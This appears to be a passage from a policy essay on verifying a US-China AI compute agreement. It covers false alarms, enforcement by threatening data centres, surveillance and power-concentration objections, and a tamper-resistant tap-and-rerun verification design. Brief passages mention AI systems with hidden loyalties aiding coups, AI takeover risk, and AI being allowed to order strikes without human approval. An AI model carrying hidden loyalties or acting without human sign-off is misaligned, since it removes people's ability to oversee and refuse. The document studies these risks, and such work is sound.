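Supporters of automated checks hope that machines can verify more while intruding less. Daley agrees that they can, but argues that the same analysis extracts more from whatever the checks reveal. Even the narrowest verifier described earlier, which receives only signed totals of chip-hours and energy, would accumulate reports from which an analyst might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its equipment fails. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research publications, the reports might reveal a development schedule. The monitored state must also worry that future analysts will study the stored data with better tools.

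He describes a loop that could follow. A state that fears such inferences shares less, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the original fear. A technically better monitor could therefore make agreement harder.

The argument shows only that this could happen. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the minimum access needed to prove compliance and the maximum access that is safe to give. The range between them grows only if the minimum falls faster, and Daley measures neither. Spy satellites made the first strategic arms agreements between the superpowers possible by reducing the need for inspectors. But a satellite photographs a silo from outside, whereas most of the secrets in AI are inside the building.

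Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. The equipment itself should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they see are not enough. The monitored state should also be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions in a row or combines the answers with outside data. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that this would work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Whether a data centre can prove compliance without showing its secrets is largely an engineering question, which a later section takes up, though no design can limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

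### After detection

Even if engineers build a verifier that reports a breach without exposing anything else, Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the difficult part began after detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains. His article "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, made the same point.

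Iklé considered four kinds of reaction to a detected violation: world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further and punish. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts why Iklé had little faith in the milder ones. The public forgets quickly, and an injured government may not want to put its other policies at risk. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheat gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been.

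This complicates the case for a narrow verifier. Its supporters count on the injured state to resume its own AI programme once it learns of a breach, which is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. Resuming limits the damage if the warning comes early, but a state already tempted to race may not mind provoking a race. Iklé thought that to deter such a state, the others must show they are ready to spend more on defence and risk more intense competition, a readiness that a verifier can't supply.

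### Fault, error or cheating

Before anyone responds to an alarm, someone has to decide what happened. The site that declared only inference but shows nine days of power use typical of training may have a faulty meter, or its operator may have mislabelled a permitted job. The company may also have broken the rules, either without its government's knowledge or on its orders. Deciding among these explanations is the attribution problem. It matters because the right response might be a new meter, a corrected record, a prosecution or the end of the agreement.

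Alarms will often be false even if the equipment is good. Suppose a verifier takes a daily reading from each of 1,000 sites, and an honest site sets off an alarm on one day in 10,000. That produces about 37 false alarms a year. If one site a year cheats and the verifier always catches it, only about one alarm in 38 is genuine. Even if the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, there would be three or four false alarms for every genuine one. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that honest states never set off alarms. They note that a deal becomes harder to sustain the further this is from true, because a state that expects to be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply.

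Some violations may not trigger any single alarm that can be investigated. A developer could split a training run among companies in several countries, so that each part stays below the limit and every local record is accurate. Daley treats this as a separate problem from finding a hidden cluster, because the verifier must decide which parts belong together and who is responsible for the whole run.

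Then the accuser has to convince others. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, but Roberts shows that the United States struggled to provide it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but many allies were not persuaded. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently failed to convince critics that anyone had worked on weapons there. Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish anyone. States also care less about violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

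### Plan A's answer and the missing judge

Under Plan A, each side would put the data centres it builds after signing where the other could reach them. Friedman describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If either country broke out of the deal, its rival could destroy the computers that the breakout depended on, though it would lose its own in return. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The threat is a response to Iklé that needs neither world opinion nor a coalition. It is a punishment in his sense because a violator would lose what it had hoped to use, and in theory it is enough to make both sides comply without a common government.

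Plan A leaves disputes to bargaining between two sides that can each wreck the other's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the result would be "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critique suggests that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

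The threat also lacks a clear trigger. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because radar can detect a launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. The critic argues that the only sign that an AI project had become dangerous would be roughly an agreement among experts famous for disagreeing. If the signal is that unclear, a government will worry that its rival might act for some unrelated reason. China might calculate that it would come out ahead if both countries lost their AI chips, because its economy depends on them less than the American economy does. Beijing might also distrust an American president's judgement. Friedman adds that, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, computers within a rival's reach give their owner a reason to act first during a false alarm.

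The plan's author who defended a loosely structured deal also invited the critic to propose a better governance structure, saying the team would gladly adopt one that worked. The critic answered that leaders would be trading a diffuse, uncertain danger from AI for a definite vulnerability to their greatest rival.

The author's defence is reasonable for openness about research, which helps even without a judge. It is less convincing for the threat to compute. Neither country now has a standing arrangement for wrecking the other's data centres, so creating one without agreeing when to use it could add a new danger.

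Older agreements did better than this without a world court. Roberts notes that the superpowers set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to consider questions about compliance with their strategic arms agreements, and a similar body under the 1987 missile treaty. Such a commission is useful even without a casting vote, because it gives a government somewhere to raise a doubt and hear an explanation before it does anything irreversible. It can't make either side honest, and Roberts describes some Soviet violations as egregious. But Plan A could adopt something like it without solving the harder problem of who outvotes whom.

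A commission would still depend on its members' judgment. Plan A describes hypothetical failures in which the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee or approve a safety argument because they want the project to succeed. The prospect of losing a data centre may discourage a leader from cheating deliberately, but it does much less to stop an official from sincerely reading ambiguous evidence in his government's favour.

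### What a better sensor could settle

A better sensor could reduce false alarms, and a second instrument of a different design could show whether the first had failed. Evidence from equipment that both sides had built and tested would be harder to dismiss than one government's intelligence reports. Daley suggests starting the tests before negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave and independent teams to reproduce the results. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

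How much governments can settle with sensors depends mostly on the rule. "No undeclared training run above an agreed size" describes an event that an instrument might record, so governments could decide in advance what counts as a breach and how to respond. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of trade privileges. Daley also proposes monitoring during training, because a report that arrives after the developer has finished and copied a model is too late to be a warning. Under such a rule, the critic's objection about triggers is much weaker. It remains strong against the wider parts of Plan A, in which governments must decide whether a new research technique is dangerous, something no instrument measures.

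Even the simple rule would need people to revise it. Training keeps getting more efficient, and some models gain abilities by using more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. A verifier could then correctly report that everyone was complying with a limit that no longer constrained what AI could do. The two governments would have to negotiate a new limit, and the country that had gained more from the change would have less reason to agree.

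## The objection that monitoring infrastructure concentrates power

When two governments renegotiate a limit on AI, each can protect its own interests, but the people and companies whose work runs through the monitored data centres take no part in the talks. Some critics of Plan A worry less about a government cheating on the agreement than about one that complies but also uses the monitoring equipment for other purposes.

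Monitoring equipment could give more power to the international body that does the checking, to each government over its own citizens and companies, or to the leading states acting together over everyone else. The limits that keep a verifier's role narrow apply only to the international body.

### Why a well-equipped tyranny might last

This worry is older than the AI boom. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last. Enemies defeated Nazi Germany in war. The Soviet Union and China changed from within, because Stalin's and Mao's successors were less committed to the system. The existence of freer and richer countries also made it harder for officials and citizens to keep believing in their own system.

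Caplan then considered what could remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance would help rulers find dissent, longer lives would postpone the problem of succession, and a world government would leave no freer country to compare with. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His reasoning suggests asking whether a monitoring scheme improves surveillance and whether it removes rivals. He also warned that uniting countries against a global threat might be more dangerous than the threat itself.

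In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the opposite fear, that too little surveillance could leave a society open to destruction. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a technology that destroys any civilisation that finds it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon in a kitchen, for example, a society that couldn't watch small groups closely would not survive for long. Bostrom described a system that might be sufficient, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software would pass suspicious recordings to human officers. He roughly estimated that it would cost on the order of 1 per cent of world output.

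Bostrom argued that the more likely such a technology is, the stronger the reason to want surveillance of this kind, but he did not recommend building this system. He acknowledged that creating the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk, even if its builders never intend to use it.

A device that reports how many chip-hours a data centre has used is far less intrusive than a camera around everyone's neck. Two states that check each other remain rivals, so Caplan's second worry does not seem to apply. Whether his first applies depends on what the equipment can read and who can access it.

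### What the limits on a verifier leave out

A body that receives signed totals and has no force of its own would be hard to use for tyranny. A corrupt official could leak figures or file a false report, but could not arrest anyone or read anyone's messages. Critics who picture a world police force are objecting to something that most of these proposals do not include. The MIRI treaty is an exception, since its agency could order owners to switch off their chips.

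The same limits do little to protect citizens from their own government. Suppose a sealed device reduces the traffic from a network tap to a single yes or no for the foreign party. The building's operator has to obey the law of the host state, whose government could order the operator to hand over the traffic before it reached the device. The foreign party would still receive the correct answer, so nobody would have broken the agreement.

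A verifier whose mandate is only to report the size of training runs could not act against a member government that reads its citizens' queries, or even report it. To do either, it would need the authority to examine how governments treat their own people, which is the kind of general power that a narrow mandate is meant to avoid.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made a related objection to Plan A, which the AI Futures Project quotes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier thinks the planners are so worried about companies centralising power that they hand the state the tools of repression. He says the verification is designed to "detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse".

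AI may make monitoring tools more dangerous than they used to be. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed others to go along with them. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check. The paper's concerns are systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Monitoring equipment doesn't create any of these, but a government that licenses every large data centre and can see what runs there is well placed to obtain exclusive access.

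A thin institution is less able to limit the leading states' power over everyone else, because it may be what gives them that power. In the essay that introduced Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says control of the chip supply would be easy to establish, because the companies that design and make advanced chips are in the United States, China, or "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries would later join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that the plan doesn't strictly need.

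Two states that check each other directly need no secretariat, which keeps the new institution small. But other countries then have no assembly to speak in and no inspectors to appeal to, whereas a larger treaty body would at least give them a vote. If the two powers also set the limit on AI for everyone, the result is closer to the world without rival states that Caplan feared, although no world government exists and the two may still compete over everything else.

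Plan A would spread computing widely, giving the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040, China 20 per cent and other countries 45 per cent, according to figures that Forethought takes from the plan. But much of that compute would be where a great power could destroy it. Countries would also keep some chips in storage, out of their rivals' reach, in the proportions they held before the deal, with 80 per cent belonging to the United States, 8 per cent to China and 12 per cent to everyone else. If the agreement collapsed and the great powers carried out their threats to destroy compute, the rest of the world's share would therefore fall from 45 per cent to about 12 per cent.

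### Who could read the queries

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most concrete version of the surveillance objection. Plan A would place optical network taps on nearly all the computing that answers users' queries. On the critic's reading, governments could then obtain those queries in plain text. Plan A also expects most of the economy to run on AI. People would use it to plan businesses, design products and run for office, so anyone with access to the queries could read almost anything.

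The plan's main protection is zero data retention, under which AI companies do not store users' queries. The critic says the plan would cap how much computing could run this way worldwide. The table's first two columns give the critic's figures. The other columns follow from those figures, assuming that every cap is reached and the world has eight billion people.

| Protection for queries | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Chips and people |
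|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100 thousand | 0.0001 per cent | One chip per 80,000 people |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1 per cent | One chip per 80 people |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9 per cent | About 12 chips per person |

About a thousandth of the computing would therefore have any protection, and only a millionth would have full protection. The protected amounts are capped, so these shares would depend on how much computing the world had. If it had only a billion H100-equivalents and filled the protected categories first, about 10 per cent would have some protection.

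A small share of computing could also cover a large share of conversations. One H100 can serve many people at once if the model is small, so one protected chip for every 80 people might be enough for much everyday chat. Most of the unprotected chips would presumably be doing research or running factories. This is how Alexander can say that Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI while the critic says the guarantee is thin. But the critic adds that only comparatively weak systems could run under these protections, so a journalist or opposition politician who wanted the best available advice would have to ask for it where a government could see the conversation.

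They would also have few alternatives. Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Few people run such models at home today, but the critic points out that a medium-sized company can run one on its own servers, and that small providers already sell privacy as a service. The critic compares this with strong encryption. Most people never think about encryption, but if enough people use it, a government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes to need it can switch to it.

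How much power monitoring concentrates depends partly on engineering choices that governments have yet to make. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that record only fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular fingerprint, and that data would go to a separate facility built to protect privacy. With these taps, verification wouldn't require a stream of readable queries. But someone has to keep the original data until the deadline for a challenge has passed, so the design seems to rule out strict zero data retention. A short deadline would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it.

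Even the best tap would not stop a government from abandoning the promise of privacy. The critic calls Plan A's approach to genuine privacy "a hope, which is not a plan", noting that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either power from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to make them respect zero data retention.

### The near twin of every plan

A commenter on the critique generalized this argument. For any plan that deals with the dangers of AI without concentrating power, the commenter says, there is another that is identical except that it gives extra power to whoever carries it out. The governments and companies in charge would always do better by choosing the second plan. One example is Plan A without zero data retention, and the commenter asks why China would sign the original when it could sign that version instead.

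The commenter saw only two ways to prevent power from concentrating without a complete halt to advanced AI. Voters might care enough about the protections to reject any politician who dropped them, which the commenter thought very unlikely. Or someone might design a plan whose managers could not collude. Seeing no such design, the commenter concluded that only a complete halt would work.

Some governments have kept to constitutional limits on their power for a long time, even though they would always gain by dropping them, because courts, voters and rival parties make that risky. So the argument cannot hold in every case. A halt to AI development could also be abused, because governments could close private laboratories and keep their own.

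The objection is much stronger against some parts of Plan A than others. The US and China each need to know where the other's chips are. If either stopped providing that information, the other would have a reason to leave, so both governments have an interest in defending this part of the deal. But neither government needs the other's citizens to have private conversations with an AI. Each could drop zero data retention at home without giving its rival a reason to complain, and the two might find it convenient to drop it together.

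Publishing research falls somewhere in between, because each government wants to see the other's training methods but neither needs the public to see them. In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader proposed a version of the deal without publication. Chinese officials would be stationed permanently in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones, while the law would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances. The reader wanted to slow down research and prevent human extinction. Another commenter replied that the two governments would then both know about any very efficient method for building superintelligence, and could probably hide more computing than anyone else. Fear can thus lead people to turn the plan into one that concentrates power, even if nobody wants to be a dictator.

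Supporters of Plan A concede some of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander accepts that a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open weights without the requirement to publish algorithms. In the discussion of the reply to Krier, one of the plan's authors wrote that the plan does not require total research transparency and is compatible with weaker versions. This flexibility makes Plan A easier to adopt, but its authors rely on publication to explain how it would spread power, and the commenter's point was that governments can remove such features without breaking the rest.

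### What a race would do

*Plan A* argues that its critics should compare monitoring with what would happen if nobody slowed down. In that case, it predicts, one company, or the government that takes it over, would reach superintelligence first and gain more power than any inspector could. *AI-Enabled Coups* supports this point, because a secret race makes it easy for a small group to get exclusive access to the strongest systems. A secret project could also give its systems hidden loyalties that outsiders would have little chance of discovering. As protections, the report recommends wider access and more transparency.

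Plan A would slow the race and let others catch up, since any company with enough compute could use the published research to build a model comparable to the best one. Alexander reports that the planners forecast about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. If a president then wanted to use AI against opponents, others would have AI of similar quality.

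The proposal favors publishing research over releasing models, partly because outsiders can check training code and data for a hidden agenda more easily than they can check a finished model's parameters, which are mostly unreadable numbers. The other reason given is that a covert project would gain less from published research than from a model it could download. Some commenters doubted the first reason, because several techniques for examining AI systems need the finished model. One author then admitted that outsiders could not read most of the training data themselves and would have to rely on AI systems to audit it. Publication would therefore spread knowledge of how companies build AI, but outsiders would be less able to check it than the word "total" suggests.

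The response to Krier also argues that the taps would give the American government little it doesn't have, because it can already see into data centres if it wants to, and a president can direct a company under the Defense Production Act or block its products with export controls. According to Alexander, the US government recently banned an Anthropic model temporarily and allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. Taps and published research would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can see now.

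Users have less privacy today than some critics assume. Alexander describes a mass shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account because of troubling posts. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the authorities, but the company decided not to. No international agreement was involved when staff read these conversations. Zero data retention would end that practice for the users it covered.

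But direct access to hardware could remove obstacles that a government faces when it has to ask a company for data. Commenters on the critique pointed out that American officials can compel a company to hand over stored conversations if they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. An official who wanted them for some other purpose would have to deceive the company, and another commenter noted that using emergency powers against a company loses a government political support and may fail in court. One of the plan's authors accepted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

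Alexander's comparison with drug regulation has a similar gap. He likens the chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories register, pharmacies undergo inspections, and doctors can look up each sale in a database. He thinks the rules would move chip-making from about the 40th to the 75th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. These estimates may be about right for Nvidia, but they don't measure the effect on AI users. A prescription database holds only prescriptions, while a tap on an AI service could collect anything its users discussed.

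The planners have offered to change the features that critics dislike most. Replying to the critique, one of Plan A's authors said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of computing under zero data retention. Another commenter objected that without the ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. The offer is serious, but dropping the ban would reduce the risk of tyranny while increasing the risk of mass death, and nobody in the discussion had estimated either risk.

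Changing the rules on which data to keep looks easier. A verifier checking for prohibited training has little use for a person's medical questions. One commenter suggested that a classifier could keep only queries about hazards such as biological weapons, and warn users when it keeps theirs. Someone would still have to decide what counts as hazardous, and a government could quietly add topics to the list of hazards.

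Another commenter thought competition might protect privacy better than a promise. Published research would leave companies with similar models, so they would need something else to sell, and privacy is an obvious choice. European governments that wanted to process state secrets on a European company's AI would insist on audits to show that no other European government was listening. These governments would be powerful parties harmed by any breach, which zero data retention lacks. The critic doubted that Europe would extend the same protection to foreigners, or that the European Union, China and the United States value privacy enough to compete over it.

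Regulating American companies before any deal with China, as Kokotajlo now prefers, would at first weaken the outside checks, because no foreign inspector would have a right to see what Washington had installed until China joined. Checking compliance with his rule on dividing compute could still reveal much less than tapping every cable. The policies listed in Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview include privacy-preserving auditing tools and more AI expertise in government.

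### Davidson's fear of a broken deal

Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has argued that secret races concentrate power. His Forethought essay on Plan A is sympathetic to the plan, but he worries about what would happen if the deal broke down. Under the plan, software improvements pause around 2030 while the number of chips keeps growing. Compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.

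Davidson calls the accumulated chips and banned algorithms "dry tinder". He uses the planners' own estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. A breakdown in 2033, after a hundredfold increase in compute, would therefore make the explosion about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a breakdown in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

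If he is right, the deal could produce the kind of concentration of power it is meant to prevent. A project that secretly broke the rules might have superintelligence, and a decisive advantage over everyone else, before the others had agreed on a response. Plan A also spreads chips and knowledge among more companies and countries, which makes it harder for one government to dominate while the deal lasts but leaves more of them able to try if it fails.

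Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the plan's threat to destroy a violator's data centres. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to choose between destroying America's data centres and losing its own as well, or keeping its own and joining the race. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, since they could quickly replace what was lost. He suggests that reliable AI systems might be allowed to decide to bomb data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove the chance for a person to refuse an order, which is one of the checks he wants to keep in his work on coups.

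Davidson also fears that China would catch up under the plan and so be in a stronger position to win any later race, and that a Chinese victory would probably end in a single global dictator. He considers this objection far from decisive because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

Davidson's preferred variant would first halt the construction of chip factories and data centres, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. This would leave less hardware available to fuel a sudden jump in capabilities. It should also be easier to change later, since governments can add data centres more easily than they can persuade anyone to demolish them. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and he says he is unsure which approach is safer.

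### Compared with what

The disagreement about power depends heavily on what each side expects to happen without the monitoring. Ramez Naam, a writer who opposes Plan A, says it violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. He accepts that its authors mean to prevent authoritarianism but finds their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He compares the plan with a free society much like today's, but with more safety work and independent audits. He says evidence of very rapid AI progress and a real risk of losing control of AI would change his mind.

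In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026), which collects this exchange, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that critics like Naam compare Plan A with a world that races ahead and has nothing go badly wrong. Mowshowitz expects the race to end with AI systems in charge, so he prefers almost any arrangement that keeps humans in control. He does not endorse Plan A as written, and he agrees that its downsides would be real if superintelligence never came. He also points out that democracies have accepted heavy restrictions in wars and during Covid without becoming totalitarian. This is somewhat reassuring, but most wartime powers were expected to end, whereas Plan A would need its equipment for at least ten years.

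A commenter asked the critic of the taps how likely it was that the world would get through an intelligence explosion with freely available models that people could run themselves. The critic thought the chance was pretty low, because governments would probably ban such models anyway, but saw no reason to give up on privacy when safety researchers don't give up on other unlikely goals. On that view, people should still resist the parts of Plan A that make things worse, even though the plan may be no worse for privacy than what is coming.

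MIRI's draft treaty, which acknowledges some authoritarian risk, uses the same baseline as Plan A. Whether that baseline is right depends on the forecast for superintelligence. If superintelligence is decades away, the right baseline is the power governments have today, and a large monitoring system is hard to justify. If it is a few years away and one company may control it, a monitoring tap that a future government might abuse could be the smaller danger.

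Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which of these worlds he lives in. He says Plan A improves on schemes that let a few powers cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves, because its threat to computing falls on everyone. He suggests that the two camps should agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology could accept these triggers because they don't expect them to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would keep it, since people have passed many supposed red lines in AI with little thought.

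Waiting for triggers would avoid building Bostrom's turnkey system for a danger that might never arrive. But officials would then be installing the equipment during an emergency, when they would have the least time to design protections for the people whose queries passed through it.

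## Can a data centre prove compliance without showing its secrets?

If nothing readable ever left the data centre, people whose queries pass through monitoring equipment would have much less to fear, companies could protect their models, and governments could protect their military work. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a verifier would get enough evidence to prove compliance without learning anything that its own side could exploit. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, and one of the most detailed is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from MIRI that builds on the fingerprinting taps described earlier.

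The draft assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government that has conspired with all its companies to break the rules in secret, and the verifier is a government that has conspired with its own to steal the prover's models and data. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

The draft calls for the system to record evidence of every forward pass, meaning each time a model processes an input. The narrowest verifier described earlier would receive only totals of chip-hours and energy, which Cankaya considers too coarse to catch covert AI development. With the more detailed evidence, a verifier could check which models a site runs and even what people use them for, so privacy would depend entirely on how much of that evidence got out.

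### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose the United States and China have agreed that companies will run only models on an approved list, and someone in Shanghai asks a Chinese chatbot to summarise a contract. The Chinese operator is the prover and the US government is the verifier.

The request goes to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, which exchange data with the outside world only through cables fitted with network taps. The tap receives a single stream of bytes that mixes the contract, the summary, other people's queries, file transfers and maintenance traffic. It has no software and cannot interpret any of this. It cuts the stream into pieces and calculates a hash of each one.

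A cryptographic commitment relies on a kind of fingerprint called a hash. Changing one letter of the contract would change the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same hash.

The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the Americans, who store them. The operator keeps the readable data and an index of which hashes belong to which piece of work. It also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap doesn't add the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

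Weeks later, the Americans pick some hashes at random, and one of them comes from the contract. They send this challenge along a one-way link to an isolated room inside the Chinese data centre. The operator has to supply the data behind the hash, the matching entry in the index, and the technical details that anyone would need to repeat the work. The computers in the room then:

1. check that the data gives the recorded hash
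2. run the declared model again on the contract and compare the result with the recorded summary
3. check that the work was permitted, in this case by looking for the model on the approved list.

An operator who has lost or altered the data fails the first step, and one who secretly used a different model should fail the second, because that model would have produced a different summary. If everything matches, the room releases only the hashes that the Americans asked about, which they already had. They learn that one randomly chosen piece of work was compliant, but not that it was a contract. If something is wrong, the room can release the hashes of the suspicious records. Cankaya leaves the subsequent investigation out of the design because it is partly a political matter.

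The room can also run new inspection software on old records, so a cheat would have to anticipate what future software might detect. But rechecking old records also gives governments a reason to make operators keep users' readable queries for longer.

### Getting the same answer twice

The second step works only if the rerun gives exactly the same result, and AI chips don't guarantee this. They store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the chip rounds the 1 away. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Running a large model takes a vast number of additions, and their order can depend on how many queries the chips are processing together.

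If near matches passed the check, an operator could hide information in the differences. The three sets of computers in the room might also produce different results. Cankaya thinks operators can avoid both problems by recording the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how they divided the work between chips, and how many queries the chips processed at once. Only the number of queries changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has written software that reproduces the rounding for a model with four billion parameters, but it is a proof of concept and hasn't been optimised for speed.

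For the checks to be complete, someone has to be able to explain almost everything that leaves the monitored chips, not just reproduce the models' answers. Much of that traffic has nothing to do with AI work. The draft asks engineers how feasible complete checks are, and whether collecting evidence of every forward pass is too ambitious.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust. Cankaya says they failed with all but extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing its chemical composition, without adding a component or altering the layout. Such sabotage is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore recommends giving up on mutually trusted processors.

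Each side would bring its own computers to the room. There would be at least three sets, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different sources. All of them would receive the same inputs, and a result would leave the room only if every set produced it. If the American computers were rigged to leak Chinese code, their output would differ from that of the Chinese computers and would not be released. The same would happen if the Chinese computers approved prohibited work, because the American ones would give a different result. An attacker would have to compromise every set in the same way at the same time.

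Both sides would still have to trust the parts that direct light between the computers, but these are simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter, which sends the same signal to two places, can be two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Other parts let light through in only one direction. Before sending a message to the verifier, the prover's equipment converts it from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the brightness or timing of the light. The verifier's equipment gets a copy of the result, so the prover can't alter the message without being noticed.

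Computers simple enough for a government to trust are far too slow to rerun a large AI model. Instead, a small trusted device can give the inputs to a fast chip that nobody has to trust. The chip reruns the model, and the device compares the result with the answer the operator recorded. The chip can't fake a match because the device doesn't give it the recorded answer.

It is hard to stop a malicious device from leaking information through deliberate errors. A wrong output blocks the release, and the verifier can learn something from the block. Each such fault can leak only one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many faults should trigger an investigation.

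Nuclear researchers have built something like the isolated room. Their system, CIVET, analysed detector readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a pass or a fail. But CIVET only had to analyse one kind of measurement, whereas the isolated room would have to run almost any AI model on almost any data.

### What people would still have to guard

The less the parties trust the chips, the more they depend on physical security. If someone could plug in an extra cable or replace a tap, the hashes would be worthless. Under Cankaya's design, guards, cameras and sensors would continuously monitor:

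- who enters the data centre and which devices they touch
- radio and sound signals from the servers
- the cables of the taps and other sensors
- the area around the building.

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts, sensors and anti-tampering seals, and check who made each device. Cankaya doesn't expect seals and similar devices alone to withstand a determined state in the near future, and so assumes someone will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

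The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, but a foreign guard who never sees a file could still learn when new chips arrive, how often equipment fails, and which visitors come during a crisis. Coe and Vaynman's example of Iraq shows why a government might worry about this. The draft suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members have varied backgrounds and watch one another, but this would only reduce the risk of spying.

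The isolated rooms would need even stricter protection, because they would handle models and customers' data on computers that the verifier partly controls. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaking from a room could matter. Each room might be as small as three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But if every site has its own room, something could go wrong in many places, and if several sites share one, sensitive data has to be sent to it. The draft does not choose between these options.

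Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps on the much busier cables inside the building would probably have to be introduced in phases and check only random samples of the traffic. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

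### How few records a verifier has to check

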